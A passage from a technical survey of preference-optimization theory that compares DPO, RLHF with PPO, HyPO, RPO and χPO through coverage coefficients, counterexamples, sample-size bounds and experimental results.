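| 15.0% | 75.5% | 9.5% | 0.69 | −∞ |
| 0.2% | 0.8% | 99% | 0.11 | −∞ |

The policy in the top row is π_β, which has the best penalized score. The policy in the bottom row nearly always gives the worst answer, and no number of comparisons can rule it out.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail even if it has recovered the true rewards themselves, not just the differences between them, with a small mean squared error under π_ref. They fix the unknown shift in the rewards with the normalizing constant of the optimal policy. This assumption excludes the bottom policy but not the middle one, whose implicit rewards for the plain and thorough answers are each only 0.01 too low. If both rewards are too low by e, the padded answer gets probability 1 − exp(−e/β), which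 is 9.5% here. This probability shrinks with e but is positive for every e above zero, and any positive probability makes the KL divergence infinite. So whenever π_ref gives some response zero probability, some policy satisfies the accuracy assumption but has a penalized score of minus infinity.

The proposition shows that accuracy on the data does not rule out such a policy, but it does not show that gradient descent would find one. The size of the failure also depends on how policies are scored. By reward alone, the middle policy is only 0.06 worse than π_β, and the difference vanishes as e goes to zero. The bottom policy, which is consistent with the comparisons but violates the accuracy assumption, is 0.64 worse.

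Identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, has the same weakness. Even with unlimited data, its loss determines only the ratio between the probabilities of the two covered responses and leaves the third response's probability unconstrained. Song and colleagues conjecture that other losses that contrast a preferred response with a rejected one share this weakness.

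Two months earlier, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) had given a simpler example. Its π_ref gives two responses probability 50% each and a third response probability zero, and the data contain one comparison, in which the first response beats the second. The DPO loss of a policy that gives these two responses probabilities a and b is log(1 + (b/a)^β), which is minimized when b = 0, for any a > 0. A policy that gives the first response 10% of the time and the unseen third response 90% of the time therefore minimizes the loss. PPO with a KL penalty cannot learn this policy, because π_ref gives the third response no probability.

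Xu and colleagues also proved that any policy found by fitting a reward model and optimizing it with PPO minimizes the DPO loss. PPO's solutions are a proper subset of DPO's, so DPO can in principle make every mistake that PPO makes by exploiting a reward model, and some that PPO does not.

Song and colleagues objected to the example because a response that always wins must have an infinitely higher reward, and because the example lets the implicit reward be wrong by any amount. Their own construction has bounded rewards, noisy labels and a nearly exact implicit reward, so it shows that the problem does not come from extreme data or a bad fit.

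Experiments by Xu and colleagues suggest that the problem can also arise when no response has zero probability. They trained small networks on 8 prompts with 8 possible responses each and left many responses out of the comparisons. DPO raised one of the omitted responses from a probability of 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some omitted responses, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low. In a larger test, they trained Llama-2-7B on a safety dataset, starting from a model fine-tuned on unrelated instructions. The share of safe responses reached 55.4% with DPO and 99.5% with PPO. Fine-tuning the starting model on the dataset's safe responses first, which brings π_ref closer to the data, raised DPO's share to 71.8%.

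### A guarantee for DPO under all-policy coverage

When π_ref covers every policy, accuracy on the data is enough. A DPO policy π̂ exactly maximizes its own implicit reward r̂ minus the KL penalty, so the earlier argument about maximizing a learned reward also works for the penalized score. The comparator π★ is now the best penalized policy, and the KL penalties cancel:

J_β(π★) − J_β(π̂) ≤ E_π★[r − r̂] + E_π̂[r̂ − r].

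The change-of-measure inequality then bounds the right-hand side by a constant times C × (root-mean-square reward error under π_ref), where C is the worst-case density ratio over all policies. In the counterexample, both C and the implicit reward of the padded answer are infinite. The theorem shows that all-policy coverage is sufficient for a guarantee of this kind, and the counterexample shows that it is necessary.

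If "all policies" is taken literally, the condition is nearly impossible for a language model to meet with a reasonably small C. One of the policies always gives the response that is least likely under π_ref, so C is 1 divided by that response's probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens. The least likely of them has a probability of at most about 10^−470, so C is at least about 10^470.

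### What unlabelled samples add

People don't label the responses that RLHF samples in its second stage, and the reward model stays fixed, so these responses add no information about what people prefer.

Online samples make it possible to estimate KL(π ‖ π_ref), which is an average over the policy's own responses. About one in ten samples from the middle policy in the table would be the padded answer, and the penalty on it would be infinite. No comparison in the data contains the padded answer, so the DPO loss never evaluates its density ratio. DPO's regularization applies only to responses in the data.

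In the setting of Song and colleagues, neither DPO nor a reward model with online sampling can learn the reward of a response the data doesn't cover. Online sampling helps by keeping the policy away from such responses. Later accounts sometimes confuse this with exploration. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey from January 2026, explains the result by saying that online methods can discover high-reward responses that the data missed. Methods that collect new labels during training can do that, but they have their own theory. The code-generation results of Xu and colleagues belong with those methods, because PPO received fresh test results for the programs it wrote. It solved 22.4% of the problems in a programming-contest benchmark, while DPO solved none.

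Song and colleagues state their guarantee for RLHF using KL-ball coverage, a condition from an earlier analysis. For a number k, let C_k be the largest density ratio π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x) over all prompts, all responses and all policies whose average KL divergence from π_ref is at most k. These policies form the "ball" around π_ref. C_k grows with k and never exceeds the all-policy coefficient. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) uses the same condition and adds a version with the KL divergence taken in the other direction.

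KL-ball coverage is useful only if the trained policy stays inside the ball, and a bounded reward model ensures this. Suppose that every learned reward lies between −R′ and R′, and that π̂ maximizes expected learned reward minus β times the KL divergence. The reference policy pays no penalty, so its score on this objective is simply E_ref[r̂]. Since π̂ scores at least as high,

E_π̂[r̂] − β KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref) ≥ E_ref[r̂].

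Rearranging gives

KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref) ≤ (E_π̂[r̂] − E_ref[r̂]) / β ≤ 2R′/β.

Song and colleagues derive the same inequality from the closed form of the optimal policy. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the divergence is at most 20. If the true reward lies in the same range, the comparator is inside the ball as well, and the earlier proof goes through with a smaller coefficient:

J_β(π★) − J_β(π̂) ≤ constant × C_k × (root-mean-square reward error under π_ref), with k = 2R′/β.

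In the example where π_ref never gives the padded answer, no policy in the ball can give it either. The largest possible ratio is then 1/0.2 = 5, for a policy that always gives the thorough answer, while the all-policy coefficient is infinite. Since the mean squared error shrinks like 1/n, the theorem requires on the order of C_k²/ε² comparisons. This conversion from error to sample size comes from *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024), which uses the same coverage condition and obtains a better rate with a second round of labelled data.

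### How much of the separation survives

The result depends heavily on the assumption that learned rewards are bounded. Song and colleagues acknowledge that without it, RLHF also fails on their counterexample. If the reward model could give the padded answer an arbitrarily high reward, the optimized policy would almost always give that answer. They consider this unrealistic because developers routinely clip or normalize rewards during training. DPO has no corresponding step, and its implicit reward is a log density ratio, which can become very large wherever π_ref is very small. Zhao and colleagues give the same reason for fitting an explicit reward model in their analysis.

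Real language models also give every response some probability, since their output layer assigns a positive probability to each token. This makes the KL divergence finite, but a milder version of the failure remains. If π_ref gives the padded answer a probability of 10^−20 instead of zero, the middle policy in the table, which gives that answer 9.5% of the time, still fits the data almost perfectly. Its KL divergence is now about 4.9 and its penalized score about 0.20, compared with 0.56 for the untrained reference policy. That much probability corresponds to an implicit reward of about 5 for the padded answer, although the true reward is 0.1. If a reward model capped at 1 made the worst possible error and gave the padded answer the full 1, the cap would keep the KL penalty effective, and the optimized policy would produce that answer only about three times in 10^19.

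An appendix to the paper contains another construction, in which π_ref assigns the troublesome response a positive probability. If that probability is 1/n⁴ and DPO's implicit reward for the response is too high by n, the mean squared error is 1/n². With n = 10 and β = 0.1, the mean squared error is 0.01 and π_ref produces the response once in 10,000 samples, but the DPO policy π̂ produces it almost every time. The forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π̂), is at least 90.

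Once every response has positive probability, however, KL-ball coverage is barely weaker than all-policy coverage. Moving a share s of π_ref's probability to a single response that had probability p gives a policy whose KL divergence from π_ref is at most s · log(1/p) and whose density ratio on that response is at least s/p. For p = 10^−20, log(1/p) is about 46, so a ball of radius 20 contains a policy with s = 0.43 and a ratio above 4 × 10^19. The all-policy coefficient is 10^20, about twice as large. Song and colleagues know that a small KL divergence permits enormous ratios, so they assume that C_k is reasonably small instead of deriving it.

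The form of the trained policy gives a better bound. Its density ratio is exp(r̂/β)/Z, and Z is at least exp(−R′/β), so the ratio never exceeds exp(2R′/β), however small π_ref is. This requires no coverage assumption. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is about 5 × 10^8, which is far below 10^20 but still much too large for a useful sample-size bound. Halving β squares the limit. For real models, the theorem explains why a bounded reward and an on-policy penalty should help, but its coefficients are too large to predict how much they help.

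A later theorem is consistent with the separation and shows that it depends on the restriction on the reward model. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that RLHF and DPO have the same optimal solutions whatever the coverage and however many comparisons there are. They assume exact optimization and a reward class that matches the policy class, so the reward model can represent every implicit reward a policy can encode. Such a reward model may give an uncovered response as extreme a reward as DPO can, which removes RLHF's advantage. Swamy and colleagues also report experimental evidence against explanations of RLHF's advantage that rest solely on better regularization, and they favour one in which rewards are easier to learn than policies.

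It is also unclear whether RLHF needs KL-ball coverage or could succeed with less, because the paper proves no lower bound for RLHF. The paper conjectures that single-policy coverage would not be enough, because the KL penalty is too weak to act as pessimism. A month later, Huang and colleagues made a similar argument and replaced the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty.

### HyPO: adding the missing penalty to DPO

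If the trouble with DPO is that its KL divergence is uncontrolled, one remedy is to discard every policy with a divergence above 2R′/β and minimize the DPO loss over the rest. Song and colleagues prove that the result satisfies the same kind of guarantee as RLHF, with C_k as the coefficient. Nobody can filter the policies of a neural network in this way, so their practical algorithm, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), turns the constraint into a penalty and minimizes

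DPO loss + λ KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Each training step uses a batch of logged comparisons for the first term. For the second term, the current model generates new responses to prompts from the dataset, and the update lowers the probability of any responses that have become much more likely than they were under π_ref. HyPO needs no reward model or new labels. The guarantee covers only the constrained version. One has to choose λ by trial, and the summarization experiments used 0.0001.

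Those experiments, from 2024, trained two small Pythia models to summarize posts from Reddit in the TL;DR dataset. GPT-4 judged the summaries.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO reduced the KL divergence by 40% on the 1.4B model and 29% on the 2.8B model, as the penalty should. The quality gains are less certain. At 1.4B, each method's win rate had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points across three training runs, so the 4-point gain could partly be luck. The 6-point gain at 2.8B is clearer. When training continued for five passes over the data, DPO drifted much further from π_ref than HyPO.

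Song and colleagues also fine-tuned the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct for general chat. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of instruction following, the win rate after correcting for length was 26.0% for the original model, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, the original model scored 8.10, compared with 7.75 after DPO and 8.09 after HyPO. Averages over five tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly differed. HyPO also had a penalty on response length, which DPO lacked, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the KL term.

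Sampling makes training slower. The chat run took 18 hours with HyPO and 3 with DPO on the same eight GPUs. HyPO also remained behind PPO on the summarization task, and Song and colleagues take this as a sign that coverage does not explain the whole advantage of online RLHF. They suggest that an explicit reward model may generalize better than an implicit one. (The HyPO in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) is a different method, which changes when the loss uses the reference model.)

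### When DPO is right about a response it has never seen

During DPO training, the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses often fall together. The lost probability must go to responses outside the data, which looks like the failure in the counterexample. Song and colleagues show that this shift can also be a sign of success if the model's structure lets it generalize correctly.

Their example has three responses with two features each. The true reward is the first feature plus ten times the second, and π_ref gives each response a probability of one third. The data contain comparisons between responses 1 and 2 only. (The paper prints the two reward weights in the opposite order, which would make response 1 the best and spoil the example.)

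| Response | Features | True reward | In the data | Probability after DPO (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | yes | 0.01% |
| 2 | (½, ½) | 5.5 | yes | 1.1% |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 10 | no | 98.9% |

The policies in this example are softmax-linear, meaning that the log-probability of a response is linear in its features, up to a constant. Going from response 1 to response 2 changes the features by (−½, ½), as does going from response 2 to response 3, so both steps must change the log-probability by the same amount. With enough comparisons, DPO learns that response 2 has a reward 4.5 higher than response 1 and makes its log-probability 4.5 higher too. The log-probability of response 3 must then be another 4.5 higher. Although response 2 won nearly 99% of its comparisons, its probability falls from 33% to about 1% because response 3, which is even better, gets most of the probability.

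The data do not cover response 3 at all when coverage is measured by density ratios. If responses 1 and 2 are equally common in the data, the feature-based coefficient is only 10, because the features of response 3 are twice those of response 2 minus those of response 1. All-policy coverage holds in this feature-based sense, so the example agrees with the positive theorem for DPO. If the three probabilities could vary independently, the same comparisons would fix only the ratio between the probabilities of responses 1 and 2, and response 3 could end up with any probability below 1.

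Song and colleagues checked both cases in simulation. In the first, 100 responses had 16 features each, and 10,000 comparisons covered 50 of them but not the best one. Both DPO and an online method made the best response more likely and the preferred responses in the data less likely on average. In the second, 500 responses had no shared features, and the comparisons covered half of them. DPO increased the average probability of the uncovered half, although their rewards were random and nothing in the data indicated which were good.

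Even informative features do not guarantee correct extrapolation. Song and colleagues point out in the published version that the data may contain a response almost identical to the best one, and that a small error in the learned reward can then shift the probability to that response instead. This mistake is harmless because the two responses are nearly equally good. A language model can make worse mistakes, since its internal features are not guaranteed to determine the reward.

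Experiments on language models confirm that the two probabilities fall, but do not settle where the lost probability goes. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) finds that the combined probability of the preferred and rejected responses declines steadily under DPO. It infers that the model moves towards irrelevant or inconsistent responses, and attributes this to both the form of the loss and the lack of new data. The measurement does not establish that inference, because two particular long responses have almost no probability to begin with, and the probability they lose could have gone to better ones. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports the same joint decline on Pythia-410M, with probability concentrating on outputs the model was already confident about.

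*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a reason to expect this concentration. It shows that a single DPO gradient step can shift probability to responses that nobody preferred, especially those that were already likely. In its experiment, such a response became more probable during DPO training, regardless of its quality, because supervised fine-tuning had already made it likely.

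## Mid-2024: adding a supervised term to the DPO loss

HyPO supplies DPO's missing KL penalty by sampling from the model during training. Three papers from May 2024 instead proposed adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the DPO loss, which takes less compute because it needs no sampling. The term raises the probability of responses from a baseline, such as the preferred responses in the dataset. Developers had already tried similar terms to stop those probabilities from falling. The papers argued that the term is a form of pessimism, so training can succeed even when the data cover only the comparator. Their argument depends on a convexity condition that language models are unlikely to satisfy.

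### From a worst-case reward to a supervised loss

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, take the max-min rule of Zhan and colleagues and replace its confidence set with a penalty on poor fit, an option for which Zhan and colleagues gave no sample-size bound. Let L(r) be the average negative log-likelihood of the labels under a reward function r, so that L(r) is small when r fits well. The method looks for the policy that solves

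max over π, min over r: α ( E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) ) + L(r).

For each policy, the inner minimization selects a reward function that fits the labels reasonably well but gives the policy little advantage over the baseline. The weight α > 0 sets the degree of pessimism. With a larger α, the selected reward function can fit the labels less well if it lowers the policy's advantage enough.

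To avoid a new search over reward functions for every policy, Liu and colleagues exchange the max and the min, so that the choice of reward function comes first. For a fixed r, the best policy is the familiar π_r = π_ref exp(r/β) / Z_r, and the largest possible value of E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of β log Z_r(x) over prompts. This leaves

min over r: α E_base[ β log Z_r(x) − r(x, a) ] + L(r).

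Taking logarithms in the formula for π_r gives r = β log(π_r / π_ref) + β log Z_r. The expression in square brackets therefore equals −β log(π_r / π_ref), and the normalizing constant, which nobody can compute for a language model, drops out. It also drops out of L(r), which depends only on reward differences and so becomes the DPO loss of π_r. Since π_ref is fixed, the problem is now to minimize

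DPO loss + αβ E_base[ −log π(a | x) ]

over policies. The added term is the ordinary supervised loss on baseline responses. Liu and colleagues call the method Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO).

The algebra also shows why imitation can act as pessimism. Averaged over baseline responses, −β log(π_r / π_ref) equals the penalized advantage of r's best policy over the baseline, measured under r. If r is far too high for some response, its best policy puts less probability on the baseline responses, which raises the supervised loss.

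In the example with plain, thorough and padded answers, the DPO loss does not determine the padded answer's probability when no comparison includes that answer, but the supervised term does. If the baseline is the preferred responses in the data, the supervised loss is lowest when that probability is zero. If the baseline is π_ref, which gives the padded answer 1% of the time, the supervised loss is lowest at 1%. Both figures assume that α is small enough to leave the ratio of the other two answers' probabilities nearly unchanged. Changing β in DPO would not determine the padded answer's probability, because β only rescales the update from each comparison, while the supervised term changes the update's direction.

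### The guarantee and its assumptions

For the max-min problem, Liu and colleagues assume that the reward class contains the true reward and that all its rewards lie between 0 and R. Policies may use only responses that π_ref can produce. With α and β both of order 1/√n, the loss against any comparator π★ is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

[ 0.61 (1 + e^R)² (C² + 1) √(log(N/δ)) + KL(π★ ‖ π_ref) ] / √n.

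Here N measures the size of the reward class, and C is Zhan and colleagues' pair-based coefficient for the comparator and the baseline. The loss is measured in true reward, without a KL penalty.

The proof shows why the learned policy's coverage does not appear. Let r be the worst-case reward function for the comparator, and let Δ be its root-mean-square error in reward differences on the data. Since the learned policy has the highest worst-case score, its loss is at most

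CΔ − cΔ²/α + (a term of order 1/(αn)) + β KL(π★ ‖ π_ref),

where c depends on R. The first term limits how far r can undervalue the comparator. The second reflects how much worse r fits the labels than the true reward does, apart from sampling noise, which the third term bounds. Whatever Δ is, the first two terms together cannot exceed αC²/(4c), so setting α to order 1/√n makes the whole bound shrink like 1/√n.

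The bound grows with C², while the confidence-set bound grows with C, so the number of comparisons needed for a given guarantee grows like C⁴ instead of C². Using C to choose α would remove the difference, but C is unknown in practice. With R = 1, C² = 5, a million candidate reward functions and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires about 4.4 million comparisons to guarantee a loss below 0.1.

To extend the guarantee to the DPO-plus-supervised loss, Liu and colleagues must justify swapping the max and min. They assume that the reward class is compact and "convex-like". A class is convex-like if, for any two of its reward functions and any weighted average of their objective values, a single function in the class has an objective at least as low as that average for every policy. Linear rewards satisfy this condition because the average of two linear functions is also linear. The KL penalty then makes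 the best policy for each reward function unique, so the policy that solves the swapped problem also solves the original.

### Two other derivations

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, start from the reward model. They add a penalty to the usual maximum-likelihood loss, proportional to the highest penalized score any policy could reach under the reward function. This favours cautious reward functions among those that fit about equally well. Comparisons determine rewards only up to a shift, so they fix the shift by requiring the average reward under a fixed "calibration policy" to be zero. The same algebra then gives the same loss, with the calibration policy as the baseline. Reversing the sign of the added term gives an optimistic method for online training, where new labels can correct an overestimate.

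If the calibration policy is π_ref, the supervised term equals KL(π_ref ‖ π) up to a constant. Unlike the usual KL(π ‖ π_ref), this reversed KL can be estimated using only samples from π_ref.

For linear rewards, Cen and colleagues bound the loss by a quantity of order 1/√n times coverage factors. One factor is the comparator's feature coefficient, and another measures how well the data cover the learned policy relative to the calibration policy. If the data never vary in a direction on which the learned policy relies, the latter factor can grow with n and make the bound useless. So even for linear rewards, their theorem as stated is not a pure single-policy guarantee.

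Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, bring back an explicit reward model. They train the policy with a squared-error loss so that the difference in its implicit reward between two responses matches the difference in the reward model's scores. These score differences are finite targets, whereas DPO can keep widening the implicit reward gap without limit when each pair has only one label.

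To allow for errors in the reward model, they use several reward models and maximize the policy's worst-case penalized advantage over π_ref. Their practical loss adds a multiple of KL(π_ref ‖ π) to the distillation error for the closest-matching reward model. Replacing that error with the DPO loss again gives DPO plus a supervised term, with π_ref as the baseline. Because π_ref also produces the rejected responses, this version stops their probabilities from falling to zero, which a supervised term on preferred responses alone does not do.

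### Experiments from 2024

Liu and colleagues trained two models of about 7 billion parameters, one based on Mistral and one on Gemma. They trained the Mistral model on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset with about 60,000 prompts, and the Gemma model on a smaller mixture of public datasets. RPO used the same settings as DPO but added the supervised term on preferred responses, with α = 0.005. GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers on 150 held-out prompts, and Liu and colleagues also tested the models on two chat benchmarks.

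| Model and test | DPO | RPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, head-to-head win rate | 44.0% | 56.0% |
| Mistral, MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.28 | 7.38 |
| Mistral, AlpacaEval 2.0, length-corrected | 21.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemma, head-to-head win rate | 46.0% | 54.0% |
| Gemma, MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| Gemma, AlpacaEval 2.0, length-corrected | 15.4% | 15.5% |

RPO was ahead on every test, but mostly by small margins. With 150 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about 4 points, so neither head-to-head result is conclusive alone. The preferred responses also kept a higher probability under RPO, but this is weak evidence of less overoptimization because the added term trains the model to keep that probability high.

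Cen and colleagues tested their offline method on multiple-choice science questions, with comparisons between the correct answer and each wrong one. DPO's accuracy dropped substantially after 1,000 training steps, while their method's did not.

To study length bias, Fisch and colleagues relabelled a summarization dataset with an oracle reward model and selected 30,000 pairs, varying the share in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. When the longer summary won in half the pairs or fewer, all three distillation methods scored higher than DPO under the oracle. An ensemble of five reward models with different length biases generally did best. DPO with only the KL term added had no advantage over the distillation methods, which suggests that the explicit reward models mattered more than the supervised term.

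### The convexity objection

The reward functions that a given neural network can represent do not generally form a convex class, because the average of two such functions may require a larger network. In July 2024, Huang and colleagues constructed a problem in which this lack of convexity makes the single-policy guarantee of the DPO-plus-supervised loss fail.

The problem has two prompts and a class of two reward functions. On one prompt, half of π_ref's responses are a safe response with reward 1/2. Two rare responses each have probability 1/(2n). One has reward 1 and the other 0, and the two reward functions disagree only about which. In about 13.5% of datasets with n comparisons, neither rare response appears, so both reward functions fit the labels equally well. By symmetry, each also gives its own best policy the same advantage, so the exchanged objective is tied for every α and may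 select the wrong reward function.

With n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, the best policy for the wrong reward function gives the worthless rare response to this prompt 96% of the time, so its expected reward is 0.02. A policy that always gives the safe response earns 0.5, and its density ratio is only 2.

The original max-min rule avoids this mistake. A policy that favours one rare response does badly under one of the two reward functions, so the rule selects a compromise that gives the safe response 99.8% of the time. This compromise is the best policy for the average of the two functions, under which both rare responses have a reward of 1/2, no more than the safe one. The average function fits the labels as well as the other two do, and the exchanged objective would select it if the class contained it, as a convex class would. The example also contradicts the theorem behind the worst-case objective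 of Fisch and colleagues, which searches only among policies that are optimal for one of the reward models.

A stronger KL penalty does not restore the guarantee. The penalty starts to keep the policy away from the rare responses once β exceeds 1/(2 log n), which is 0.072 for n = 1,000. But a β that large also keeps the policy too close to π_ref on the other prompt, where the safe response is only slightly better than the rest, and the resulting loss is at least of order 1/log n. This lower bound only halves when n grows from a thousand to a million, while a bound of order 1/√n shrinks by a factor of about 32. The theorem of Liu and colleagues sets β = 1/√n, which is below the 1/(2 log n) threshold once n passes about 75.

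The result rules out a single-policy guarantee for arbitrary reward classes. It does not show that the supervised term makes DPO worse, since plain DPO (α = 0) fails on the same problem, or that a large network will fail in this way. If the policy could give the four responses any probabilities, the reward class would be convex and the supervised term would work as intended. A large network falls somewhere between this case and a class of two functions. It can approximate many averages, but the theorems do not establish that it can approximate the ones that matter. For ordinary practice, then, there is no longer a proof that the supervised term is enough, and how well it works remains open.

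### Self-play and pessimistic reward models

*Self-Play with Adversarial Critic* (Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) reaches a single-policy guarantee by training repeatedly instead of minimizing a single loss function. The policy plays against a critic that evaluates it pessimistically. According to Huang and colleagues, reaching a loss of ε takes about 1/ε² rounds, or about 100 rounds for ε = 0.1, and each round involves an optimization problem similar to DPO's.

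The method also needs an unusual form of realizability. For every policy π in the class, the class must contain another policy π′ such that β log(π / π′) equals the true reward, up to a constant that depends on the prompt. DPO's analysis requires this only for the pair π_β and π_ref. Applied repeatedly, the stronger condition implies that the class also contains policies that avoid high-reward responses more and more strongly.

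In practice, three rounds of self-play were enough to improve benchmark scores. The same Mistral model that Liu and colleagues used averaged 60.1 on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning before preference training, 62.0 after DPO, and 64.5 after the third round of self-play.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, make the reward model itself pessimistic and then optimize a policy against it without a KL penalty. They first train an ordinary reward model, then fine-tune it against best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from a base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. No other way of choosing among the same responses gives a higher average reward under that model, so the inner maximization requires only sampling. Each update lowers the scores of the responses that the reward model currently ranks highest, relative to responses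 from π_ref, while a second term preserves the fit to the labels.

They tested the result on Reddit summarization with Pythia-1B, using 64 samples per prompt during reward fine-tuning. A larger model judged the generated summaries against human-written ones.

| Reward model | KL penalty in PPO | Win rate | KL from π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | no | 7.2% | 192.6 |
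| Pessimistic | yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | no | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without the KL penalty, PPO exploited the ordinary reward model and produced very poor summaries. With the pessimistic reward model it did not, even though the policy moved far from π_ref, so a large KL divergence is not in itself a sign of overoptimization. On this task, pessimism could replace the penalty but improved on it only slightly, since the best pessimistic result was 0.6 points above ordinary PPO with the penalty. The advantage was clearer in continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where the pessimistic method scored 98.3 and ordinary PPO scored 91.8.

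The accompanying theorem has nearly the same bound as Liu and colleagues' theorem, but without the term KL(π★ ‖ π_ref)/√n. For a comparator with a KL divergence of 114 and a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, that term alone is 1.14, which is more than the whole range of rewards between 0 and 1. In exchange, the theorem covers only comparators that arise from best-of-n sampling. It does not state a convexity condition, but the method solves the problem with the minimum on the outside, so Huang and colleagues' objection appears to apply here too.

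In the same experiments, RPO, which includes the supervised term, did worse than DPO. It won 34.0% of the summary comparisons, compared with 38.8% for DPO, and scored 93.5 on the film reviews, compared with 95.0. The experiments did not reproduce the gains from 2024, but these models are much smaller than the ones Liu and colleagues trained, and the results may depend on tuning.

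## July 2024: chi-squared regularization and guarantees under single-policy coverage

Huang and colleagues, who showed that a supervised term does not guarantee success under single-policy coverage, proposed χ²-Preference Optimization (χPO) as an alternative in the same paper. χPO penalizes departures from the reference policy more strongly than DPO does, and it changes only one function in the DPO loss. Its guarantee requires the data to cover only the comparator policy and does not require a convex reward class. If the theorem's assumptions hold, overoptimization is partly due to the algorithm, because a dataset with poor coverage can contain enough information to compete with every well-covered policy even when DPO fails on the same data.

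### A penalty that measures coverage

The chi-squared divergence of a policy π from the reference policy is

D_χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ E_ref[(π / π_ref − 1)²].

The density ratio averages 1 under π_ref, so expanding the square leaves ½(E_ref[(π / π_ref)²] − 1). The expectation that remains is the average coverage coefficient, which gives

C(π) = 1 + 2 D_χ²(π ‖ π_ref).

Penalizing the chi-squared divergence is therefore equivalent to penalizing C, up to constants. By the change-of-measure inequality, the reward error under π is at most √C times the error on the data, so the penalty is larger for policies whose rewards are harder to estimate from the data.

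The KL divergence measures the same departures on a logarithmic scale. The table uses the earlier example, where π_ref assigns probabilities 0.79, 0.20 and 0.01 to the plain, thorough and padded answers. The last row adds a response that π_ref almost never generates.

| Policy | C | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always plain | 1.27 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Always thorough | 5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Always padded | 100 | 4.6 | 49.5 |
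| Always a response with probability 10^−20 | 10^20 | 46 | 5 × 10^19 |

Between "always thorough" and "always padded", the limit on the reward error grows by a factor of 4.5, the KL divergence by a factor of only 2.9, and the chi-squared divergence by a factor of about 25. Farther from the reference policy, the possible error far outgrows the KL penalty but not the chi-squared penalty.

Earlier work on numerical rewards used a similar penalty, E_π[1 / π_ref], which Huang and colleagues consider unsuitable when there are many possible responses. Even for the reference policy, that penalty equals the number of responses the policy can give, while C(π_ref) is always 1.

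### From the penalty to a training loss

One could fit a reward model and then use PPO to maximize its reward minus a chi-squared penalty. Avoiding the separate reward model, as DPO does, requires expressing the reward in terms of its optimal policy.

Suppose the penalty is β E_ref[f(π / π_ref)] for some convex function f. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot improve the objective. The quantity r − β f′(π / π_ref) must therefore be the same for all responses to a prompt that have positive probability. Calling this common value Z(x) gives

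r(x, a) = β f′(π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x)) + Z(x).

For the KL divergence, f(z) = z log z and f′(z) = log z + 1, which gives DPO's implicit reward up to a constant. For the chi-squared divergence, f(z) = ½(z − 1)² and f′(z) = z − 1. This derivative stays finite as z falls to 0, so the optimal policy can give a response zero probability, and the formula no longer holds for that response.

In the three-response example, the true rewards are 0.5 for the plain answer, 0.8 for the thorough one and 0.1 for the padded one. With β = 0.1, the best policy under a pure chi-squared penalty gives the thorough answer 68% of the time, the plain one 32%, and the padded one never. The policy would be the same if the padded answer's reward were 0.4 or −10, so nobody can recover that reward from the policy. The formula puts the padded answer's reward 0.34 below the thorough one's, but the true gap is 0.7. A DPO-style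 loss built on this formula would therefore fit the wrong preference probabilities.

Adding a KL penalty solves this problem. With f(z) = ½(z − 1)² + z log z, the derivative is

φ(z) = z + log z,

which falls to minus infinity as z approaches 0. Every response that π_ref can produce then keeps a positive probability, and the formula holds for all of them. The shift Z(x) cancels in comparisons, as it does in DPO, and the χPO loss is the average of

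−log σ( clip[ β φ(π(a⁺ | x) / π_ref(a⁺ | x)) − β φ(π(a⁻ | x) / π_ref(a⁻ | x)) ] ).

The clip keeps the difference between −2R and 2R, where R is the largest possible reward. Apart from the clip, the only change from DPO is the extra z in the link function φ. The chi-squared part makes the method pessimistic, and the KL part makes the rewriting possible. Any weight on the KL part above 0 and at most 1 gives the same guarantee up to a small constant. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) derives a variant with the same mixed penalty and link function for data that include both numerical ratings and comparisons.

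### Linear instead of exponential density ratios

If DPO and χPO start from the same class of bounded reward functions, they fit the same reward model to the labels and differ only in how they turn it into a policy. DPO multiplies π_ref by an exponential function of the reward. χPO applies the inverse function of φ to the reward and multiplies π_ref by the result, which is close to exponential when the reward is low but grows no faster than linearly when it is high.

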